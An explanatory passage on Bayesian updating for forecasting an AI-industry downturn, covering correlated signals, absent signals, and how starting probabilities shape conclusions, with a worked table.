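Independence means that, once the forecaster knows whether a downturn is coming, seeing one signal says nothing more about whether the other will appear. Signals with a common cause fail this test, as CoreWeave's bond yields and technology share prices do when interest rates rise. The correct multiplier for the second signal B, after the first signal A, is:

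P(B, given A and a downturn) ÷ P(B, given A and no downturn)

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each signal appears before 80% of downturns and in 40% of quiet periods. Suppose also that once A has appeared, B follows in 90% of the cases that lead to a downturn and 70% of those that do not. B then multiplies the odds of a downturn by only 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, which raises the probability from 18% to about 22%. If B always appeared when A did, the probability would stay at 18%.

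Forecasters should also count missing signals, because updating only on bad news will make them too pessimistic. With the same rates, a signal that fails to appear multiplies the odds by one third. If borrowing costs jump but an independent signal of the same strength, such as a fall in industry revenue, does not appear, the forecaster should multiply the odds by 2 and then by one third. The probability drops to about 7%, below where it started.

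The table repeats these cases for three starting points, from Grunewald's 5% to a little above the historical rate of winters.

| Evidence | Start at 5% | Start at 10% | Start at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal with a ratio of 2 | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| Two independent signals | 17% | 31% | 50% |
| Two related signals, as above | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| One signal present, another absent | 3% | 7% | 14% |

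A forecaster's starting probability matters as much as the evidence. Two independent signals raise an estimate from 5% to 17%, which is still below the 20% another forecaster might start with. People who disagree about an AI winter may therefore interpret the signals the same way and differ only in how often they think such collapses happen.
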